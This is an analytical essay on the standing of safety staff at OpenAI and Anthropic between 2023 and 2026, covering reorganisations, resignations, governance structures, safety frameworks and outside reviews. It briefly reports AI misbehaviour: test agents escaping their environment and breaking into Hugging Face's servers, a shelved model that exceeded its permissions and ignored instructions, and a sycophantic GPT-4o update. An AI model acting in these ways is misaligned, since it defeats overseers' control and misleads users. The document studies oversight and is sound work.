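After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and personality faults as grounds to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

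The evidence that OpenAI now measures more is fairly strong. With an October 2025 update to GPT-5, it introduced new tests for emotional reliance and for conversations about mental health, and compared the new version with the one from August. In a September statement reproduced by Willison, Turley said OpenAI had begun testing a system in ChatGPT that switched sensitive conversations to models designed to handle them with more care. Georgetown Law (2025) questioned whether the outside clinicians OpenAI consulted could affect its decisions when their advice conflicted with making money.

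It is less clear whether testers gained any power to stop a launch. In August 2025 OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into the larger group that trains models after their initial training, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. The team's members might now notice problems earlier, but they report to the head of the group whose work they check. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 suggests that bad behaviour can now block a launch, though in that case the safety staff had poor evaluation results as evidence. There is no publicly known case in which experienced testers' dislike of a model led the company to hold it back despite good test results.

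On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show what the testers wrote about HH before its release and what happened to their objections to later models.

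## OpenAI's safety organisation from 2023 to 2026

Between May 2024 and July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety staff at least five times. It also grew over roughly the same period from a laboratory of several hundred people into a business of several thousand. Many of the safety staff who left gave their reasons in public, so outsiders know more about them than about their counterparts at other AI companies. This evidence is skewed towards critics, though, because people who leave in protest are more likely to write about their experience than people who stay and think the work is going well.

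### The staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. Few safety oversight bodies have had so much formal independence. Within a few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. They threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

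The letter had support well beyond OpenAI's product staff. About 91% of employees signed it, so most of the researchers must have signed too. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal and jointly led OpenAI's main team on long-term risk. Employees also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Signing did not mean opposing caution, because the board had given little explanation for the dismissal and had not cited a dispute over safety.

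The episode showed that directors with formal authority to overrule a chief executive may be unable to use it if most of the staff are ready to leave with him. Later directors may still be able to delay a model, since that is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive.

### Superalignment and the teams that followed

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which had about 20 members. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years. The promise did not cover later growth, so if OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, the team would be entitled to only 2% of the total.

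The team never got the computing power it expected, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter on the AI industry. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's complaint that safety culture had come second to products. Leike was hardly a neutral witness, since he had lost an argument over resources. But computing power is one of the better signs of a team's standing, and OpenAI could have answered the complaint by publishing how much the team had received.

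Miles Brundage, who advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI closed his team too, moving its members into other departments. Brundage wrote that no leading laboratory was ready, and that he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. In February 2026 the company also broke up a small group that worked on its mission. The group's head, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left that July.

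Some of the Superalignment researchers carried on with similar projects elsewhere in the company, but closing a team still removes a manager who can ask for staff and computing power on its behalf. Changes of leader can have a similar effect. OpenAI's Preparedness team, formed in late 2023 to assess catastrophic risks, lost two heads in about sixteen months. Obsolete reported that OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

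His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had been in charge of catastrophic risk, announced in April 2025 that he had become an intern on a team building healthcare applications. Candela had been a manager since 2009 and said the work had taken him further and further from code. There is no sign that anyone pushed him out, so he appears to have preferred a junior job on a product team to leading the work on catastrophic risk.

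OpenAI told Obsolete that it had brought all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group. It said the group's chair would change every year to combine continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". A new chair may well question risks that everyone else has come to accept, as NASA's engineers did with damaged O-rings. But the safety specialists in Huising's study built their authority through years of favours and visits. A chair with a one-year term has little time to build authority that way and must rely more on the formal rules.

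It is hard to tell whether discontent has grown, because former employees have spoken more freely since May 2024. Until then, OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, the practice became public, and the company ended it. Some of the later increase in public warnings would therefore have happened even if staff had been no more worried.

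### Who advises and who decides

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's main safety framework. Under the first version, from December 2023, Mądry's team sent a monthly report to an internal advisory group, which made recommendations to Altman and the board. Altman and his executives could then decide to release a model, and the board could reverse that decision, according to The Edge Singapore. The April 2025 version keeps the same order of authority but describes the advisory group's role in more detail.

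| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the framework apply to this model, if that is unclear? | Safety Advisory Group |
| Which routes to severe harm should OpenAI prepare for? | Safety Advisory Group |
| Has the model crossed a capability threshold? | Safety Advisory Group, using a report on the test results |
| Are the safeguards good enough for a launch? | Safety Advisory Group recommends, and OpenAI's leadership decides |
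| Should the launch wait even though the leadership approves? | The board's Safety and Security Committee, with the full board |

In Abbott's terms, the group has considerable control over diagnosis but only an advisory role in treatment. This position is stronger than it looks, because once the group finds that a model has reached the High level, the published rules require safeguards before release, and executives who launched without them would be breaking the company's own commitment. A tester who says that a model feels off has no comparable rule to cite.

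However, the group's control covers only a few dangers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from the list and left it to other policies. A model that flatters its users, like the GPT-4o update released nine days after that version, would not have reached the group's thresholds.

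Two other provisions limit what the group can demand. It is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which puts some of the burden of justification on anyone who wants a long delay. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also relax its own requirements, provided it first judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the competitor. Under these written rules, competition between companies can therefore affect the decision regardless of who is in the group.

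Ordinary employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches. One former employee told Obsolete that in practice information about safety procedures was so divided up that "I could never really tell what we had promised". That was before the 2025 version, which may have helped.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. OpenAI created it in May 2024, soon after Leike's departure. Altman was an original member, and company staff took part, including Mądry and Schulman, who was then head of alignment science. That September OpenAI made it an independent board committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

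The committee can, with the full board, delay a launch until OpenAI has dealt with safety concerns. Under agreements from October 2025 with the state officials who oversee the non-profit, it can also halt a release that the company's own thresholds would allow. Its members have no product to sell, but they depend on the company's leaders to brief them on the safety evaluations for major releases. They may therefore hear about a disagreement only after executives have summarised it. A summary can omit a serious risk, as when NASA's top reviewers had a one-page chart that left out the effect of cold on the O-rings. Kolter's committee could guard against this by questioning the testers directly, without their managers present.

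### Departures as ChatGPT took priority

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT, as Google's newest model won praise and Anthropic gained business customers. Soon afterwards the Financial Times, citing ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT and that senior people were leaving (summarised by TechBriefly).

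The people it named had little in common. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on OpenAI's first reasoning model, left in January 2026 after nearly seven years to do research he found hard to do there. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025, complaining of pressure to act as an informal promoter of the company. Andrea Vallone, who joined Anthropic, was the only one who worked mainly on safety. She had run research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress.

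OpenAI had refused or cut requests for resources from researchers working on anything other than language models, and even the teams behind its video and image generators were short of resources. Nearly everything else at the company was competing with ChatGPT, so safety staff who lost resources in those months may have lost them for the same reason as the video team. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that OpenAI remained committed to long-term research and that releasing products made its science faster and more rigorous.

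Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February 2026 because OpenAI was introducing advertising in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig wrote that people had confided in the chatbot on an unprecedented scale and that the company would come under growing pressure to exploit what they had told it. OpenAI said it would label advertisements and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig objected to how the company makes money, which would put pressure on both researchers and product engineers.

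### July and August 2026

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for about two years, left OpenAI as it merged its safety and research organisations. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026), relaying a Wired report in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

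OpenAI also revealed that month that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident put its safety staff under far more public scrutiny than usual. Weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both versions.

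| | The Financial Times' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| The team | OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
| The work | Senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk | Research leaders cover cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks |
| Who is in charge | No single team has the whole picture, as Constantin interpreted the report | All the leaders report to Jain, the head of safety |

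The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Constantin added a note admitting that the outlet had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, so the article adds little to the original. The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that specialists in different teams assess different dangers and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether several specialists with the same boss are a team.

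This is partly an old dispute about wording. OpenAI had already told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work. Yet in May 2026 it still listed a Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes to its governance rules. If that post has disappeared, the July change was larger than the company's denial implies.

The arrangement matters because the risks interact. Under the 2025 framework, a model that is very good at cyberattacks and can also work unsupervised for long periods might disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor every other risk. A cyber specialist and an autonomy specialist could each find their own results tolerable and miss the risk from the two capabilities together. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could combine their findings, but both have other duties, whereas a dedicated team could have made this its main job.

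The assessments continued. On 7 August, about a week after the supposed closure, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. This speed suggests that its safety organisation was not in disarray.

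Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Critical finding requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it decides when the halt ends. The halt could last a few days or much longer, depending on how demanding the Safety Advisory Group is.

### The shelved Astra release

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its Astra model that had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its permissions and reported its actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) described the model as unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. On 29 September, at its annual developer conference, OpenAI instead launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update to a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price.

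By September 2026 OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team, put its safety staff under a research executive and begun preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet it still abandoned the launch of a new version of its most capable product because of how the model behaved in tests. This time the safety staff had measurements, whereas seventeen months earlier OpenAI had failed to act on similar faults in GPT-4o when testers had only their impressions to offer.

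The Preparedness Framework may have helped them. A company that wants to deploy a very capable model has to argue that the model will not cause severe harm on its own, and one argument the framework lists is that the model reliably follows instructions. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at cyberattacks as its predecessor, a tendency to exceed its permissions would have undermined that argument. OpenAI has not said this was the reason.

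Commercial motives could also explain the cancelled launch. A model that ignores instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and customers who gave an agent real work would soon have complained, so product managers might have wanted to cancel without any prompting from safety staff. OpenAI had Sol ready to announce and an earlier Astra to sell, so it lost less than a company with a single product would have. After the Hugging Face break-in, another incident could have brought lawsuits and frightened investors.

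The decision therefore doesn't show what would happen if safety and sales conflicted. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that scored well on every product measure, but that safety staff distrusted because of a few strange transcripts. It is also unclear who ordered the shelving. Jain explained the decision, but Altman, Glaese or Kolter's committee could have made it.

Also in September, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose board includes the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models from human feedback and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. His appointment gave the board a director who could question the company's technical claims about alignment himself. However, a board seat does not automatically put him on the committee, and he can take a side in a dispute only if he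 learns about it.

### The October dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

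In the preceding weeks, all three had posted about the dangers of AI. Balesni wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Employees at several AI companies were posting similar things at the time, which makes it less likely that the three lost their jobs because of the posts alone.

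The researchers gave their account of the dismissals in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said his managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to it was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

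Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI has good reason to guard some information, particularly details that would help someone steal a model or attack its systems. It said its inquiry had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Achiam, by then no longer at the company, wrote that safety researchers should not be free to disclose whatever technical secrets they like, but that it mattered a great deal what kind of information justified such a drastic step, in a post quoted by 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

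The dismissals could weaken safety staff even if all three researchers had broken the rules. An outside evaluator gives employees a second opinion that their managers don't control, but this works only if employees know what they may tell the evaluator. Those who are unsure will share less than the rules allow, and may leave out the detail that would have changed the evaluator's mind. The three researchers warned in their letter that colleagues had already become less willing to disagree openly. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing a clear rule on what staff may share with evaluators, without discussing anyone's case.

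### Robinson's essay

Two days after OpenAI announced the dismissals, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned after three and a half years at the company. He had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). No reports connected his departure with the dismissals. Most of the staff were so new that three and a half years made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees.

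Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He wrote that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

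Suppose each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure. Over 12 launches, the number Robinson worked on, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A company can accept that risk if failures do little harm and teach it something. The GPT-4o update did limited damage in the few days it was available, and OpenAI promised better tests afterwards. But if a failure becomes ten times as harmful, the chance per launch has to fall to 0.5% to keep the expected harm the same. A company can't achieve this by learning from its mistakes, because failures would be too rare to teach it much.

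Robinson wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He also argued that OpenAI lacked staff with working experience of safety in aviation, nuclear power or finance. His complaint was that neither its product engineers nor its researchers had ever run a dangerous system under strict rules, so adding more researchers would not help. This differs from the usual worry about staff mix, which is that product engineers are crowding out researchers.

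Boeing, NASA and Silicon Valley Bank employed many such people and failed anyway. Experienced engineers at Boeing spotted the faults in the 737 MAX's software, but their colleagues decided that no rule required a change. So hiring veterans would do little unless OpenAI also gave them the power to stop a project. Even without that power, they could help staff who already had some. For example, someone from the Navy's submarine programme would ask who may grant an exception to a safety requirement, and would be alarmed if it was the person running the project.

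The comparison with older industries is also limited because aviation became safe partly through trial and error, as crash investigations led to new rules, and nobody yet knows which rules a new AI model needs. Robinson's best reply is that airlines learned from accidents that killed at most a few hundred people at a time, and an AI company may not have accidents that small to learn from.

Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, questioned Robinson's motives. Some suggested that AI employees raise moral objections once they have made enough money, and others wanted anyone resigning on principle to disclose their shares. The point about timing is fair, but a former employee who still owns shares loses money if people believe his criticism. Robinson also praised his colleagues, writing that they "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", according to Deccan Chronicle's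 *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). His complaint was about the pace, which he had seen at close range during 12 launches.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which supports the second claim. It cancelled that launch at a late stage, however, so the example does not fully answer Robinson, who had argued that careful work should come before a model is nearly ready. A late cancellation is better than a bad release, but it can also mean that the earlier safeguards did not work.

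### Reach or independence

Supporters and critics of the July merger can both cite evidence from other industries. Supporters can argue that safety staff inside the research organisation see a model while researchers are still training it, when faults are easy to fix. By contrast, product teams at large technology companies often consulted ethics advisers only after training had finished. Research leaders may also take safety more seriously than the people who sell the product. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September that stronger models were needed to defend against other AI, but added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

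The Hugging Face break-in is the best argument for this reading. It happened during testing, before any launch, so a safety team that only reviewed finished products would have been involved too late. The merger put safety staff where the experiments are run, which is where they need to be.

In the unfavourable reading, this arrangement is a problem because the researchers whose experiments need checking now share a boss with the people who check them. Glaese is responsible for research progress as well as safety, whereas the Columbia investigators wanted a technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Suppose Jain wants to stop a training run that a research team needs to finish before a competitor does. Glaese would have to disappoint one of them. The delay from stopping would be visible at once, while the benefit might never be.

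Under the merger, safety staff report to research rather than to the people who sell ChatGPT. This gives their judgment some protection from the pressure of a growing product business, but none from ambition within research, which may be the greater danger when the riskiest experiments take place before release.

Events since July fit the favourable reading somewhat better. The Astra finding came quickly, and two months later a launch was cancelled after bad test results. But in both cases the safety staff had measured the fault, and there is no sign that research leaders disagreed. The safety staff's independence matters only when someone powerful disagrees with them, so neither case appears to have tested it.

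Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI documents the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions. It could therefore publish how often the leadership rejected the group's recommendations, and how often the group asked for more tests and got them. If the leadership has rejected none, that could mean either that the group always gets its way or that it never asks for anything difficult. The requests for more tests would help to distinguish the two. A group with real standing should sometimes have delayed a launch that the research side wanted, and the dates of the requests would show whether it had.

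## Anthropic: rapid growth under research founders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and all seven still shared control when it went public in November 2026. Most of them had been researchers, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had worked on the risks of AI since 2016. By then the company had more than 5,000 staff and was adding salespeople faster than researchers. OpenAI lost most of its best-known safety leaders during similar growth. If founders who care about safety can protect the standing of safety staff while a company hires for products and sales, this is most likely to happen at Anthropic.

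### Who holds the votes

Anthropic calls its governance structure "novel" in the registration statement for its public offering. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It also has five classes of stock. The table combines the filing's description with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

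| Holder | Voting power | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of a minority of the directors | Follows the public's vote if most founders can't agree; lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No vote on general matters; no expiry date |
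| Employees other than the founders, through Class E shares | "Certain limited matters" | No share of profits |
| Public shareholders, through Class A shares | At most 49.9% on general matters | Cannot outvote the founders |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google, through Class N shares | None, unless the law requires it | Shares gain votes if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Together, the founders therefore own about a tenth of the company, and they control just over half of the general vote.

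Founder control protects the founders' priorities, which may not include safety. Mark Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta, where product teams took over most launch reviews. Anthropic's trust is more unusual than its founder control. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They don't decide on launches, but the directors they choose could dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board dismissed its own in 2023.

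The employees' shares may matter more than the table suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The filing's cover page is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. The founders' share carries no vote on the trust's directors, so they would need another route, such as changing the trust's powers. Employees could help only if that is one of the "certain limited matters" they vote on, which the cover page doesn't name.

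If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders would need the staff's support to override the trust, which gives the makeup of the staff a formal importance it lacked at OpenAI, Boeing or NASA. Employees could then restrain the founders as well as help them. But safety staff would be a small minority of the voters. Nearly half of employees work outside the technical teams, and most have joined since the end of 2024. Every round of hiring would add voters, most of whom presumably receive stock and would lose money if a delay hurt the share price. OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board even though they had no vote.

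### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, internal experts write a risk report every three to six months, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the development or release plans that depend on it. In most cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards.

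The officer also reviews major contracts and monitors whether the policy gets enough resources. Because the officer must approve decisions about training and release, the post comes closer to stop authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only recommend safeguards. But version 3.0 of the policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

Both people who have held the post so far are Anthropic co-founders. Jared Kaplan took it over from Sam McCandlish in 2024. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), McCandlish now holds it again.

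As a co-founder, McCandlish would be hard to dismiss or leave out of a meeting, and would score very well on an index of rank like the one economists built for banks. But bank supervisors also want a risk officer to have no responsibility for earning revenue, and a founder has a large stake in the company's success. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it. McCandlish's influence is also partly personal, so a successor from outside would have the same written powers but probably much less say.

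Other employees have fairly good access to information. Those with regular clearance receive the unredacted risk reports. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, to someone other than the officer if they prefer, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Because the channel is for breaches, its usefulness depends on how much the policy forbids. A safety researcher may think a decision is dangerous even when it follows every rule, a problem Boeing's engineers had with the 737 MAX's software.

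### The February 2026 revision

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set capability levels with safeguards for each, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

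Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first situation may not come up often.

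Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the weakness of its tests. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest standards alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

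Critics thought Anthropic had broken its promises. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated the change but was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, answered that such specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

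A fixed rule is most helpful to people who would lose the argument without it. Under the earlier policy, a safety researcher could point to a crossed threshold and a missing safeguard, and executives would have had to explain why they were going ahead. Under the new policy, the researcher may have to argue about how much risk Anthropic adds when others are building similar models, and executives can often reply that a competitor would do worse.

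A rule that a company will rewrite as soon as it becomes expensive to follow protects its safety staff less than it appears to. Silicon Valley Bank also had written limits and repeatedly exceeded them. Anthropic's new policy requires the board and the trust to approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. Since April, the trust can also request an outside review and must approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

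The revision fits poorly with the idea that product and sales staff crowd out safety. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them, so research founders were behind this one. The company's stated reasons concern competitors, governments and the limits of testing. A company with fewer customers to lose might have worried less about competitors, but founders running a pure research laboratory could have reached the same conclusion.

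The head of safeguards research resigned in the same month, but the timing alone doesn't show that the resignation was a response to the revision. Later departures have a clearer link with safety. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* that one researcher's resignation prompted a wide debate in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company by November. Some of them argued that the company had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own more capable successors.

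### METR and the August risk report

Anthropic's policy treats faster AI research as a danger in itself, because it could bring all the other dangers sooner. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The company was less certain in the private version. It gave a best estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa.

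METR, the non-profit that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, read the private version. Between August and October, its staff also examined internal data on unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

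One of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's estimate for October was about two, and its staff would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Given that uncertainty, telling the public that the figure was below two was more reassuring than the evidence justified.

METR was correcting the public wording more than the analysis behind it. Anthropic's experts had recorded their doubt in the private version, but the public version left it out. NASA's warning about cold O-rings was lost between reviews in much the same way. This doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead, since removing confidential details can easily remove qualifications too. But the chief executive and the scaling officer must approve the risk reports, and having research founders in both posts was not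 enough to prevent the mistake.

METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The report cited a staff survey with too small a sample and too few answer options to show much, and counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, largely because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

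Outside experts can correct a company like Anthropic only as far as it lets them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a smaller review in October, discloses that the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

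In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings, newer results or advice from the company's lawyers may have prompted the change.

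### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security, and it wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve how reliably it follows people's intentions and values. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones.

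In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A hundred people were only about 2% of the workforce in September, but they could be a large addition to the safety teams, and they know from experience how the company builds its models. The founders changed the staff mix because they were concerned about risk. The usual worry is that a company's staff mix will change in ways that weaken that concern.

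The six-week delay itself may not slow AI much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The figure is low because Anthropic's other research and development continues in the meantime. The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect.

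This is consistent with Amodei's main reasons, since six weeks of work on security could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But it is a reason to doubt that the delay is "very substantial", as Amodei called it, at least as a way of slowing progress. The description may be fair commercially, since the company could lose a good part of its lead by launching six weeks late.

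Lifland thought more highly of the 14-day wait. The group estimated that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. But 14 days leaves little time to check a new model. In its own policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days, and METR published its verdict on the mid-July models 16 weeks after that date. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would be much more useful to reviewers.

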